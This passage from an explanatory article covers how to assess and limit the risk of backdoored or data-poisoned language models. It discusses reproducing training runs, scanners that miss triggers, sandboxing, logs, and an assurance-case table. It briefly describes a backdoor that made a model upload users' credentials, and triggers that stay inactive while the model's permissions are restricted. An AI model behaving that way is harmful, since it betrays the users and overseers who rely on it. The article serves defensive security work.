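If the weights match, the stated data and program did produce the model, but the data may still be poisoned. Poisoned documents like the 250 that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would be part of the published data, and repeating the training would reproduce their effect. Berghoff therefore treats the search for malicious data as a separate task, which is unrealistic to do entirely by hand and which automatic methods cannot yet do reliably.

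These checks therefore give less assurance than a successful run of Wheeler's method, after which a reviewer can learn what the compiler does by reading its source code. Training data shows only what the model learned from. A reviewer who finds 250 documents in which a strange word precedes gibberish will understand the problem at once, but harmless-looking examples that together create a backdoor would be much harder to recognise.

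### Limiting the damage

A user can also limit the harm from a missed backdoor. Matsuoka observes that a model running locally without network access cannot send data to anyone, whatever its weights contain. Similarly, an agent without permission to change files cannot delete them by itself. The SilentCall backdoor, which uploaded the user's credentials, would fail on a system that allowed connections only to approved addresses, unless the attacker's storage was among them.

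In a hypothetical example, a backdoor would cost a company $1 million if the model had full access to its systems and $10,000 if the model could only read selected files. If the chance of a backdoor is 1%, restricting access lowers the expected loss from $10,000 to $100. A clean scan lowers the expected loss by a factor of about eight at best.

Matsuoka recommends that a system outside the model's control decide which actions to allow, and that companies keep backups that can't be altered with the model's credentials. These measures also help against attacks that don't involve the weights and that scanning the checkpoint can't prevent, such as malicious instructions that someone plants in an agent's memory after installation.

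Logs of the model's actions can reveal a backdoor the first time it activates. They may also record the trigger, which many of the methods described earlier need.

None of this is evidence that the model is clean. A backdoor's trigger can depend on an agent's permissions, so a backdoor might stay inactive because the model has few of them. A year of good behaviour under tight restrictions would then give little reason to relax those restrictions. Restrictions also don't prevent harm that passes through people, such as when an employee copies an insecure program from the model's reply and runs it.

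### Writing the argument down

Engineers who must justify the safety of a railway signal or a medical device often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that splits an overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. A good one also states what the evidence leaves open. Liu and Tsai do this for one part of the problem. They list what repeating a conversion would establish about each type of attack, including that it would establish nothing about whether the original weights were malicious.

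The following example is for a company that wants to use a quantised, fine-tuned model to summarise internal documents.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The named publisher released this file | Valid signature from a key known to be the publisher's | The publisher may be dishonest or may have lost control of the key |
| The quantised file matches the full weights | Repeating the conversion gives identical bytes | The full weights may contain a backdoor |
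| The stated data and program produced the fine-tune | Repeating the fine-tune gives identical weights | The data or the base model may be poisoned |
| The model has no fixed trigger phrase with a fixed reply | Clean result from Microsoft's scanner | It missed 5 of 41 models, all with the same trigger |
| A missed backdoor would do little damage | No network access, read-only files, logs | Employees may act on a false summary |

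For most downloads today, the company would have no evidence to put in the second and third rows. An overall figure such as "0.12%" would hide this. The company can also see from the argument which claims support its decision. Here the decision depends mostly on the last claim, since the company could accept the model even if it thought a backdoor fairly likely, as long as the summaries are not critical.

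Someone who has already decided to use the model can fill in such a table with weak evidence and list only minor gaps, so a person with no stake in the decision should review it. The argument applies only to one file and one use. If the company later lets the model send email, the last row no longer holds, even though the weights haven't changed.
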